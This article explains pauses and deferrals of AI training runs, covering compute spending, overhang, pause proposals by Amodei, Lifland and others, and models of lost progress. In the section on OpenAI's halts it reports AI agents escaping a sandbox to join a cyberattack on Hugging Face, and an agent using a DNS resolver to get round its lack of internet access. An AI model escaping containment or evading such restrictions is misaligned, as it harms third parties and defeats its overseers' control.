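# Pausing or deferring large AI training runs: effects on later investment and racing

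## What does it mean to pause or defer a training run?

A pause on AI training is a deliberate, temporary halt to some of the computations that produce new AI models. A deferral is milder, because the developer still intends to do a particular run but starts it later. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that in November 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The effect of such a step depends a good deal on what work continues in the meantime, so it helps to know roughly how models are made and what AI companies do with their chips.

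### Training runs and their size

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, which start out random. During a training run, computers feed the model some text, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this across trillions of words. This first stage, called pretraining, is usually the largest. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to success.

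Developers and regulators measure the size of a run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ of them. To turn FLOP into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a simple formula. (They write for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development.)

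cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. For pretraining, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% on chips that peak at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 30% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 94 million chip-hours and costs about $187 million. On 40,000 chips, it takes 98 days.

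A developer that starts a training run late can still finish on time by using more chips. If the developer in this example begins six weeks late but uses 70,000 chips, it finishes on the original date, provided the larger cluster runs as efficiently. Using fewer chips for longer also has limits. Epoch AI finds that the time frontier models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. A developer that waits can start with better chips and methods, so beyond a certain length, a shorter run that starts later gives better results.

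### Where a company's computing power goes

The training run that produces a released model is the last step of a long process. Before it, an AI company runs experiments at various scales, generates artificial training data, rehearses parts of the final run, and trains models it never releases. Increasingly, it also runs AI agents that do research. The computing power used for all of this, including the final run, is called R&D compute. The company uses most of the rest of its computing power for inference, which means running finished models for customers.

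Denain and Wu give the best recent estimate of the share of R&D compute spending that goes to final training runs. For OpenAI in 2024, they estimate 9.6% of about $5 billion. Their estimates are 12.3% of $216 million for Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax's share is higher largely because of one family of video models whose training cost is uncertain. Without that family, the share falls to about 12%.

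"About 10%" is a fair but shaky shorthand. It describes one leading company two years ago and two much smaller ones. It measures final runs' share of spending, and their share of computation is probably higher because experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully tuned final run does. The figure is also a yearly average, and a big run may use far more than a tenth of the company's chips while it is under way.

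The split between R&D and customers varies as well.

- OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between the two, with a larger share for R&D the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).
- Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, in figures that Epoch AI drew from press reports.
- In the first half of 2026 Anthropic's compute bill came to $8.9 billion. Most of it went to R&D and less than a third, by estimate, to serving customers, as Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported.

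If R&D uses between half and two thirds of a company's computing power, and final training runs use a tenth of the R&D share, then final runs use roughly 5% to 7% of the total. This estimate combines figures from different companies and years, but it gives the right order of magnitude for the share of computing that a halt to final runs would directly stop.

Anthropic estimated that during one week in July 2026, AI-driven R&D used about 12% of its AI R&D compute and safety work used about 6%. EconoTimes reported these figures in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), taking them from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

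The borders between these categories are blurry, so any rule that restricts one of them has to define where it ends. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log every job and disclose the totals. (Larsen and Dean both belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing AI down.) Their scheme has to account for several awkward cases. When a model practises on tasks during training, the chips are technically doing inference. Conversations with customers may later become training data. Some chips sit idle, as spares or in racks that are not yet in use.

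The size of the final training run can also be a poor guide to how much compute went into developing a model. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop it when experiments are included, because the company's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 would still have counted as the smaller project under a limit on the size of single runs.

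### Where progress comes from

Models improve partly because companies buy or rent more computing power, and their spending on it has grown very fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at about threefold a year.

Chips also get better, so the same money buys more FLOP. OpenAI's fleet gives a rough sense of the gains, though per watt rather than per dollar. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, its power draw rose from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, a little under tenfold, while its computing capacity rose about 17-fold by Epoch AI's estimate. On those figures, computing capacity per watt nearly doubled.

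The remaining source is software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods that yield more capability from the same number of FLOP. Most of the experiments described above are run to find such improvements.

Effective compute puts hardware and software on one scale. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP this year. Over the next twelve months its researchers find methods that reach the same capability with a third of the computation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the new methods is then worth 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at this year's efficiency, and that larger number is its effective compute. If the company can also afford twice as many FLOP by then, the next run comes to 6 × 10²⁶. (The factors of two and three are invented to keep the sums easy.)

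Better pretraining methods do little for a model that has already been pretrained. They help when someone spends compute on a new run that uses them. If a company is allowed to experiment but not to train during a pause, it therefore accumulates improvements that it has not yet put to use.

### Kinds of pause

People use "pause" for measures that are all meant to slow something down but otherwise have little in common. They differ first in what they stop.

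The narrowest kind of pause delays a single run, as Anthropic's did. A broader one stops every run above some size or capability. The best-known example is the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Limits on runs can also use measures other than FLOP. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. All of these are training-only pauses as long as research, smaller experiments and chip production continue.

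A research pause also halts the work that would make later runs better. In practice, most such proposals limit the computing power for research instead of banning the research. Larsen and Dean, for example, propose that companies move chips from capabilities research to safety work and serving customers until capabilities research takes no more than 15%. By contrast, going by the shares above, a training-only pause leaves about nine tenths of R&D spending untouched, and the company may well be free to move the other tenth to experiments. This is Lifland's main objection, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), to schemes that only delay runs. He argues that they leave a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements.

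Other measures restrict the supply of computing power itself, such as a moratorium on new data centres or limits on chip production, but they are blunt. A data-centre moratorium restricts research, training and serving customers, as well as scientific systems that pose little danger, so the blogger felipecalerof rejects it in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* It does, however, limit the supply of computing power, which a training-only pause allows to keep growing.

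The effect of a pause also depends on whether it covers one company, every company in one country, or developers in many countries under an agreement. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reflects this in its definition of "pacing the frontier", which is moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a given jurisdiction. A company can carry out its pause exactly as planned and barely change when someone builds the next more capable model.

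Finally, pauses end in different ways. Some last for a fixed time, such as the six months proposed in the 2023 letter. Others last until a condition is met. Under Pachocki's proposal, the limits would hold until developers' ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Still others loosen gradually, such as a ceiling on the size of training runs that rises a little each quarter. This last type is a slowdown, and felipecalerof treats pauses and slowdowns as points on one scale of braking.

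Lifland's related distinction between conditional and unconditional pacing concerns whether a restriction applies at all. A cap on research compute that holds whatever happens is unconditional. A rule that stops a company only while it fails a risk assessment is conditional, so it might apply to one company but not another, or in one week but not the next.

These choices can be combined freely, and the combination matters more than the label. People would call both a six-week delay to one company's run and a ten-year treaty capping research compute worldwide a "pause", but evidence about one is of little use for understanding the other.

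### Overhang and the two simplest pictures

While a restriction holds, whatever it doesn't cover keeps improving. Overhang is the gap between the capability developers have and what they could quickly reach if the restriction were lifted. In the invented example, a law could forbid all runs above 10²⁶ FLOP for a year, starting just after the company finished a run of that size. Researchers would keep working, and companies would keep building data centres. When the law lapsed, the company's best model would still be near 10²⁶ FLOP, but the company would have the chips and methods for a run with an effective compute of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an overhang of a factor of six.

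This number measures an opportunity, and whether the company takes it at once depends on money, on how quickly it can get a much bigger run to work, and on how the restriction ends. If the ceiling rises slowly, the company can use only a little of the overhang at a time. If the law never lapses and nobody evades it, the overhang never produces a burst of progress, although a large overhang makes evading the law more tempting.

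There are two simple pictures of what happens after a pause. Suppose capability, on some suitable scale, rises by 10 points a year and stands at 100 when a six-month pause begins. Without the pause, it would reach 115 eighteen months later.

In one scenario, progress resumes at its old rate after the pause. For example, capability stays at 100 during a six-month pause, then rises to 110 over the following year. Every later milestone arrives six months late.

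In the other picture, capability returns to the path it would have followed without the pause and stays on it. It reaches 115 by the eighteen-month mark, having gained 15 points in a year instead of 10. The pause gives everybody six extra months with the models that already exist, and then less time than they would otherwise have had with each of the models that follow.

That last effect worries felipecalerof, who most wants more time just before AI reaches dangerous capabilities, when he thinks preparation is most useful. He expects an outcome between the two scenarios, with faster progress after the pause but not a full return to the old path. Even a permanent six-month delay would not lengthen the time available for this preparation, because the period would start six months later and pass just as quickly.

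Neither picture is likely to be exactly right, and the answer may differ between a six-week deferral at one company and a long halt to research in many countries. The following sections discuss which picture is closer to the truth for different kinds of pause.

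## Who has proposed or carried out a pause, and on what terms?

### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to a pause quickly.

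The letter's signatories said they did not want to pause AI development in general, and they suggested that researchers concentrate on making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. During the six months, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. However, the letter set no limit in FLOP, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so a company planning a new run would have had to guess whether the result would count as "more powerful" than GPT-4.

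No leading developer paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but was still building on GPT-4. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and released it in December. Musk started a competing AI company, xAI, the same year. Because no pause took place, the episode provides some evidence of how companies respond to an unenforced request, but none of what happens after a pause.

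### Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's two halts

Later in 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell short of what those models required. The promise was unilateral, so it applied regardless of what competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In June, it published an essay about having the option to slow down, which is much weaker than a commitment because it doesn't oblige a company to act.

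The next month OpenAI did pause training, for two weeks, because of a security failure. Thousands of its AI agents had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, shut the agents down, and improved its security and monitoring during the pause, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

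The public learned of the pause on 18 August, after it had ended. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), OpenAI halted only some of the training of its latest models and said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act unilaterally in the meantime. Earlier that month, the company had held back some testing of an unreleased model, Astra, after internal assessments found large advances in its coding and hacking abilities.

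The new security measures soon failed. On 20 September an agent working on a search task, supposedly without internet access, found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. It used the resolver to send queries to a public chatbot. Five days later OpenAI announced a second pause in training its most advanced models and also stopped all inference for the most capable ones. It said it would resume training once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The company also expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

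This second halt lasted about four weeks. On 23 October OpenAI said it had tightened its security, barred internet access during frontier-model training and resumed work, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The halt had covered reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks, and internal use of OpenAI's most advanced models, so pretraining may have continued throughout. That would make sense, because a model in pretraining only predicts text, while a model in reinforcement learning may run programs and use tools, which gives it more chance to escape.

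OpenAI stopped both times because something had gone wrong, and restarted when it judged the fault fixed. It did not ask competitors to stop too. The two halts lasted roughly six weeks in total, the same length as the minimum delay that Anthropic announced in November.

### Two calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to slow or stop this development, but did not say when they should do so or for how long. The letter would not by itself have stopped any training run.

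In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). By pacing, he meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm that they do. He did not mean halting model training or technical progress. He proposed three steps, which could overlap.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.
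2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which does not directly slow AI development. Amodei considers that step essential because, without inspectors, no company could tell whether its competitors were keeping to an agreed pace. The steps that would slow development depended on other companies and on governments.

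### Why Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 and wants a slowdown now

Amodei thinks the 2023 pause proposals made little sense because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive or hack. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would, he says, have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in revealing ways, so researchers can learn from them. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities and they spent it on alignment.

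This is a reasonable answer to people who wanted time for technical research, but the 2023 signatories also wanted time to write safety protocols and set up oversight, which didn't require capable agents to study. Taken alone, the same reasoning would also favor waiting beyond 2026, because next year's models will presumably be more informative still.

He therefore argues for acting now because of two dangers in waiting. The first is that AI progress has sped up sharply since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is the threat of attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which alarmed him although it did little damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.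 That forecast is his own judgement. If it is roughly right, there is only a short period when models are advanced enough for researchers to learn something useful from them but still weak enough to study safely, and a delay would help most during that period.

### Anthropic's delay

Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Smaller-scale research continues, so this is a training-only pause.

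According to the passage that StanislavKrym reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than the company had achieved so far. The security work was meant to protect the models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. No incident prompted Anthropic's decision, whereas incidents prompted both of OpenAI's halts.

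Anthropic reassigned more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards during the delay. It has also repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and built computing clusters with very limited access to make its models harder to steal, as Gangwar reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026). If the staff had stayed in their old jobs, the delay would only have postponed the training run. Their new work is an answer to Amodei's question about what to do with extra time, and reassigning them could also slow Anthropic's capabilities work if that is what they were doing before.

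January is a checkpoint, and training will not necessarily start then. Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). This condition leaves much more to the company's own judgement than OpenAI's did in September, because OpenAI had a known gap to close and could test whether it had closed it. However, Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access, so some outsiders can see what it does with the time.

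The pretraining delay is separate from the other restrictions that Amodei described in the same essay, although Johnson presents it as a delay to a model's release. Anthropic had already paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on stronger ones. During a pause in releases, a developer can still use its finished models to build the next ones, even though customers can't use them. Delaying pretraining postpones a new model's arrival without affecting the models that customers already use.

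Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it if a six-week delay to a training run set its progress back by six weeks. However, the AI Futures Project estimates from its modelling that such a delay would set progress back by only two or three days.

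Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after the company joined the stock market, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This suggests that shareholders did not expect Anthropic to lose its position because of the delay, but one day's price is weak evidence, since the company was also in the news for other reasons.

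Some readers doubted that there was much of a delay. On LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, one commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use the computing power for their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought it would be risky to fake such a public claim, because an employee would probably expose it. A third, RogerDearnaley, pointed to the reassigned staff as a real sacrifice. Outsiders cannot settle this from the date of a single run, because they do not know what Anthropic's schedule would otherwise have been.

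### What Amodei wants from governments

The November essay is mainly an outline for US legislation. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators at all frontier companies, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build its successors. He also wants the government to be able to slow frontier development directly, either by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research and development, or by blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because it rewards companies for developing safer technology.

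Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", though he accepts halting a particular model that fails a safety requirement. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

The same day, OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal calling for shared safety standards and evolving limits on the intelligence of superintelligent AI, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Like Amodei, they want rules that would also bind their competitors.

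### Too self-interested, or too weak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, also regards the plans as self-serving. The criticism has some basis, because a shared limit on the pace of development suits whoever is ahead when it begins, and Amodei himself argued in September that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a company that wanted only comfortable rules would be unlikely to propose some other parts of the plan. Amodei wants US states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from being sued for the harm they cause.

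Trump has shown little interest in a slowdown. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Condon reports that he later told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay ahead. This matters for Amodei's plan because most of it needs legislation and some of the coordination between companies needs government support.

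Other critics, who fear catastrophe from AI, find the plan too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and signal to China that the United States was serious, and the US government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland disagrees with Amodei largely about how long safety will take. He thinks that making the risk very small requires many years, far longer than any US lead over China, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary.

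The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed legislation but objects to the theory behind Anthropic's conduct, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". In this theory, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, job candidates choose the company because of it, and competitors copy the practice to recruit too. A voluntary delay is meant to work the same way. The theory works better when Anthropic is ahead, and Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz answers that even Anthropic's own standard of safety is "woefully inadequate", so spreading it does not justify speeding up the race.

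RogerDearnaley's comment uses illustrative numbers to make the usual case against one company pausing alone. Suppose a developer thinks that things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. If it drops out and the others carry on, the chance falls from 80% to 60% by its own estimate. This kind of reasoning explains how a company can ask everyone to slow down and still refuse to stop alone.

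Four weeks before Anthropic's announcement, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposed a way round this in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), a reply to the writer Scott Alexander, who had argued against unilateral pauses. Irving describes a company that stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research, and moves the staff to alignment and product work. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and offers to adapt the definition as others join. If the pause does not lead others to pause, it resumes training. This way, the company risks part of its lead rather than its whole place in the race, so RogerDearnaley's calculation no longer applies.

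Anthropic's delay resembles Irving's plan in several ways, including the reassigned staff and the definition that the company chose for itself. But Anthropic tied restarting to its own safety progress, while Irving's condition depends on what competitors do. Irving admits that his version is hard to carry out, because competitors may slow down partly, privately, or for their own reasons, and he doubts that companies are good at acting on such ambiguous evidence.

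## How much progress is lost when a run is delayed or research compute is cut?

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by two to three days. If this is right, more than nine tenths of the delay is made up between the start of the training run and the arrival of those capabilities.

The estimate comes from the AI Futures Model, the group's simulation of AI development. In it, human researchers, AI agents and experiments together produce better software. Better software and more training compute produce more capable models, which then speed up research. Many of the quantities are uncertain, so the modellers run the simulation with many plausible values and report the median. Lifland thinks two to three days is a slight underestimate. The estimate also applies only to a delay in pretraining while other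 R&D continues. In the same model, even a 14-day waiting period sets a company back further if the company keeps to it throughout.

### Why a late run can cost so little

Some simple mathematics makes the result less surprising. Let E be the effective compute behind a developer's best model. T is the number of FLOP that the developer puts into training each year, and S is software efficiency, meaning how much each FLOP is worth with the methods of the day. Then

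dE/dt = T × S

Each FLOP adds to the model at the efficiency of the day on which the developer spends it.

Suppose T stays constant and S grows tenfold a year, which is a plausible current rate, although estimates vary widely. If the developer has trained like this for a long time, E grows at the same rate as S. In units where E is 1 when a halt begins, E would have reached 10 a year later without the halt.

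Now the developer stops training for six weeks, or 0.115 years, while its researchers keep working. Without the halt, E would have risen to 10^0.115, or 1.30, so the halt leaves E 0.30 lower. When training resumes, S is the same as it would have been without the halt, so the developer adds as much effective compute each day as it would have otherwise. The loss stays at 0.30 as E grows.

| Time since the halt began | E without the halt | E with the halt | Days behind |
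|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.30 | 1.00 | 42 |
| 3 months | 1.78 | 1.47 | 30 |
| 6 months | 3.16 | 2.86 | 16 |
| 1 year | 10.0 | 9.7 | 5 |
| 2 years | 100.0 | 99.7 | 0.5 |

The last column gives the time since the uninterrupted developer passed the same level. On the day training resumes, the paused developer is six weeks behind. A year after the halt began, it is about five days behind, because the FLOP it did not use would cost little to replace by then.

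If research stops as well, S also stands still for six weeks and then continues from where it left off. E then stays six weeks behind where it would otherwise have been, so in this model the developer never recovers any of the lost time.

The size of the lasting delay depends heavily on the speed of software progress. If S grew 3.5-fold a year, the training-only halt would still leave the developer about 13 days behind after a year. If S grew tenfold a year and the developer also doubled its training hardware annually, the gap would be about two and a half days. Someone who expects very fast AI progress should therefore expect a short training-only delay to do especially little to postpone later capabilities.

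### What the illustration leaves out

The calculation assumes that the chips sit idle during the halt, that training is one continuous process, and that the halt has no effect on research. None of these assumptions is quite true, and some of the resulting errors raise the estimate while others lower it.

Idle chips are the least realistic part. A company that postpones pretraining will probably use the chips for something else, such as the later stages of training an existing model, as a commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected. It may also give them to its researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for what extra chips are worth in research:

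software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If final training runs use a tenth of R&D compute, roughly their share at OpenAI in 2024, moving those chips to experiments gives researchers 11% more computing power and speeds up software progress by about 5%. Over six weeks, that adds two days of progress, nearly half of what the developer would lose over the year. The gain would be larger if the postponed run would have used more than a tenth of the chips, as big runs often do while they are underway.

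Training isn't continuous either, because developers sometimes pretrain a new model from scratch. Suppose a company plans to start one run in November and another in May. If it postpones the first by six weeks, to January, its customers and researchers get that model six weeks later, although it will be slightly better. If the second run can still start in May, the company may lose nothing more. But if each run has to wait for the one before, every later model also arrives six weeks late, using methods that have had six more weeks to improve.

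The most important omission is the research that AI models now do. Suppose the postponed model would have made a company's research 20% faster (an invented number). Six weeks at the old pace produce only as much as five weeks at the new one, so the company loses a week of software progress. Unlike the missing FLOP, this loss doesn't shrink with time, because S itself is now a week behind.

The AI Futures Project estimates a loss of only two to three days, using its AI Futures Model, in which better AI speeds up research. Six weeks of pretraining must therefore add little to AI's contribution to research in that model. That might be wrong if the next AI model is an unusually large improvement. Two to three days is a reasonable guess for a company whose research continues at full speed. An estimate of a week or two, though more than twice as long, would also be easy to defend, but a lasting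 loss of six weeks would not.

### A tenfold cut in research compute

A limit on research has a very different effect. An analysis posted on LessWrong in 2026 adapted the AI Futures Model to the equation above and applied it to a company that loses 90% of its R&D compute. The cut falls equally on experiments, AI agents that do research, and final training runs.

In the median case, a company with a tenth of the compute takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone as an equally capable company that keeps its present inputs, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The comparison assumes that neither company's compute grows.

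Two shortcuts for estimating the slowdown give very different results. One treats the company as if it had done only a tenth of its past training, so its capability immediately drops tenfold in effective compute. This overstates the slowdown, because the company still has its best model and can keep improving it.

The opposite mistake comes from multiplying all the FLOP a company has ever spent on training by today's software efficiency. Several models of AI progress do this, including Epoch AI's GATE and the usual version of the AI Futures Model. If compute is cut tenfold, software still improves, and these models count each improvement as raising the value of every past FLOP. The cut therefore appears to slow progress by half or less. In reality, a company has to spend new FLOP to use new methods, and after the cut it has a tenth as many to spend.

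The equation dE/dt = T × S avoids both errors. The growth rate of capability, r, is T × S ÷ E. On the day of the cut, T falls to a tenth of its previous level, so r does too. S then keeps improving while E hardly changes, so r rises again until E is growing as fast as S. After that, capability can grow no faster than software improves, so the lasting slowdown depends on how the cut affects research.

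For research, the analysis uses a standard law from the economics of growth:

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^b

R is research effort, which combines labour and experiments. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. At b = 0 they get no harder, while at b = 1 each doubling of software quality halves the rate of further progress for the same effort.

Let f be the factor by which the cut reduces research effort. It will normally be less than 10, because the human researchers are still there and can drop the least useful experiments first. Let N be the slowdown, comparing the two companies at the same capability. The growth law gives

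N = f × (S of the cut company ÷ S of the other company)^b

The cut company needs better software to reach the same capability, because it has fewer FLOP. Rearranging r = T × S ÷ E gives E = T × S ÷ r. With a tenth of T and a growth rate N times lower, the cut company needs S to be 10 ÷ N times higher to have the same E. Substituting this into the equation for N gives

N = f × (10 ÷ N)^b

N = (f × 10^b)^(1/(1+b))

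If f = 4 and b = 1, then N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. At any given level of capability, the cut company has software about 1.6 times as good as its rival's. That makes further ideas 1.6 times harder to find, and the company is looking for them with a quarter of the effort, so it finds them about 6.3 times more slowly.

The extreme cases also make sense. If ideas never get harder, N equals f, so the company slows only as much as its research effort falls. If ideas get harder extremely quickly, better software can't make up for missing hardware, so N approaches 10.

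| Fall in research effort (f) | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (research unaffected) | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Greenblatt's equation gives an f of 2.8 if the company loses nine tenths of its compute but none of its labour. In practice it would lose some labour too, because its AI agents need chips. The top row describes a permanent tenfold cut to training alone. Even that slows progress if ideas get harder to find. This is consistent with the five days in the earlier illustration, where the developer got all its training hardware back after six weeks.

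### How far to trust the factor of six

The simple formula agrees fairly well with the full simulation. With everything else set to the analyst's median values, N ranges from 5.2 to about 6, depending on how capable AI is when the cut comes. If the cut comes two years before the model's automated coding milestone, the median falls to about 5.

The inputs are much weaker than the mathematics. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The other important input is how strongly software progress responds to experiment compute, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers. Those researchers may know what it is like to have somewhat fewer chips than they want, but they have not worked at a frontier company that has lost 90% of its chips. The formula also assumes that the response stays the same over that whole range. Research could slow much more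 than the researchers estimated if crucial ideas only show their value in large experiments, or less if AI agents are good at finding experiments that need less compute and are nearly as informative.

The analysis still treats training as one continuous process, so the company never has to start over on its reduced budget. That probably makes its estimate of the slowdown a little low.

The delay caused by a sixfold slowdown also depends on how far the company was from its next milestone. If it would have needed a year to get there, it now needs six, so the cut delays it by five years. A company that was two months away would be delayed by ten months.

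Less drastic limits cause smaller delays. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They use this term for the period of very rapid progress they expect once AI automates AI research. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research before the cap, so the cap would cut that share a little more than fourfold. If b = 1 and research effort is as sensitive to compute as in the worked case, the formula gives a slowdown of about 3.2 times. However, the cap is a share of the company's total compute, so the company can keep adding chips for research as it buys more.

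### What if computing power grows more slowly?

A restriction might also slow growth in the number of chips without limiting the use of existing ones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines this case. Its results are relevant to any policy that slows growth in computing power, though it does not model a pause.

They measure capability by time horizon, a metric developed for software tasks by METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation. A model with a time horizon of one hour at 50% reliability succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. Over nearly the same period, OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a roughly steady rate.

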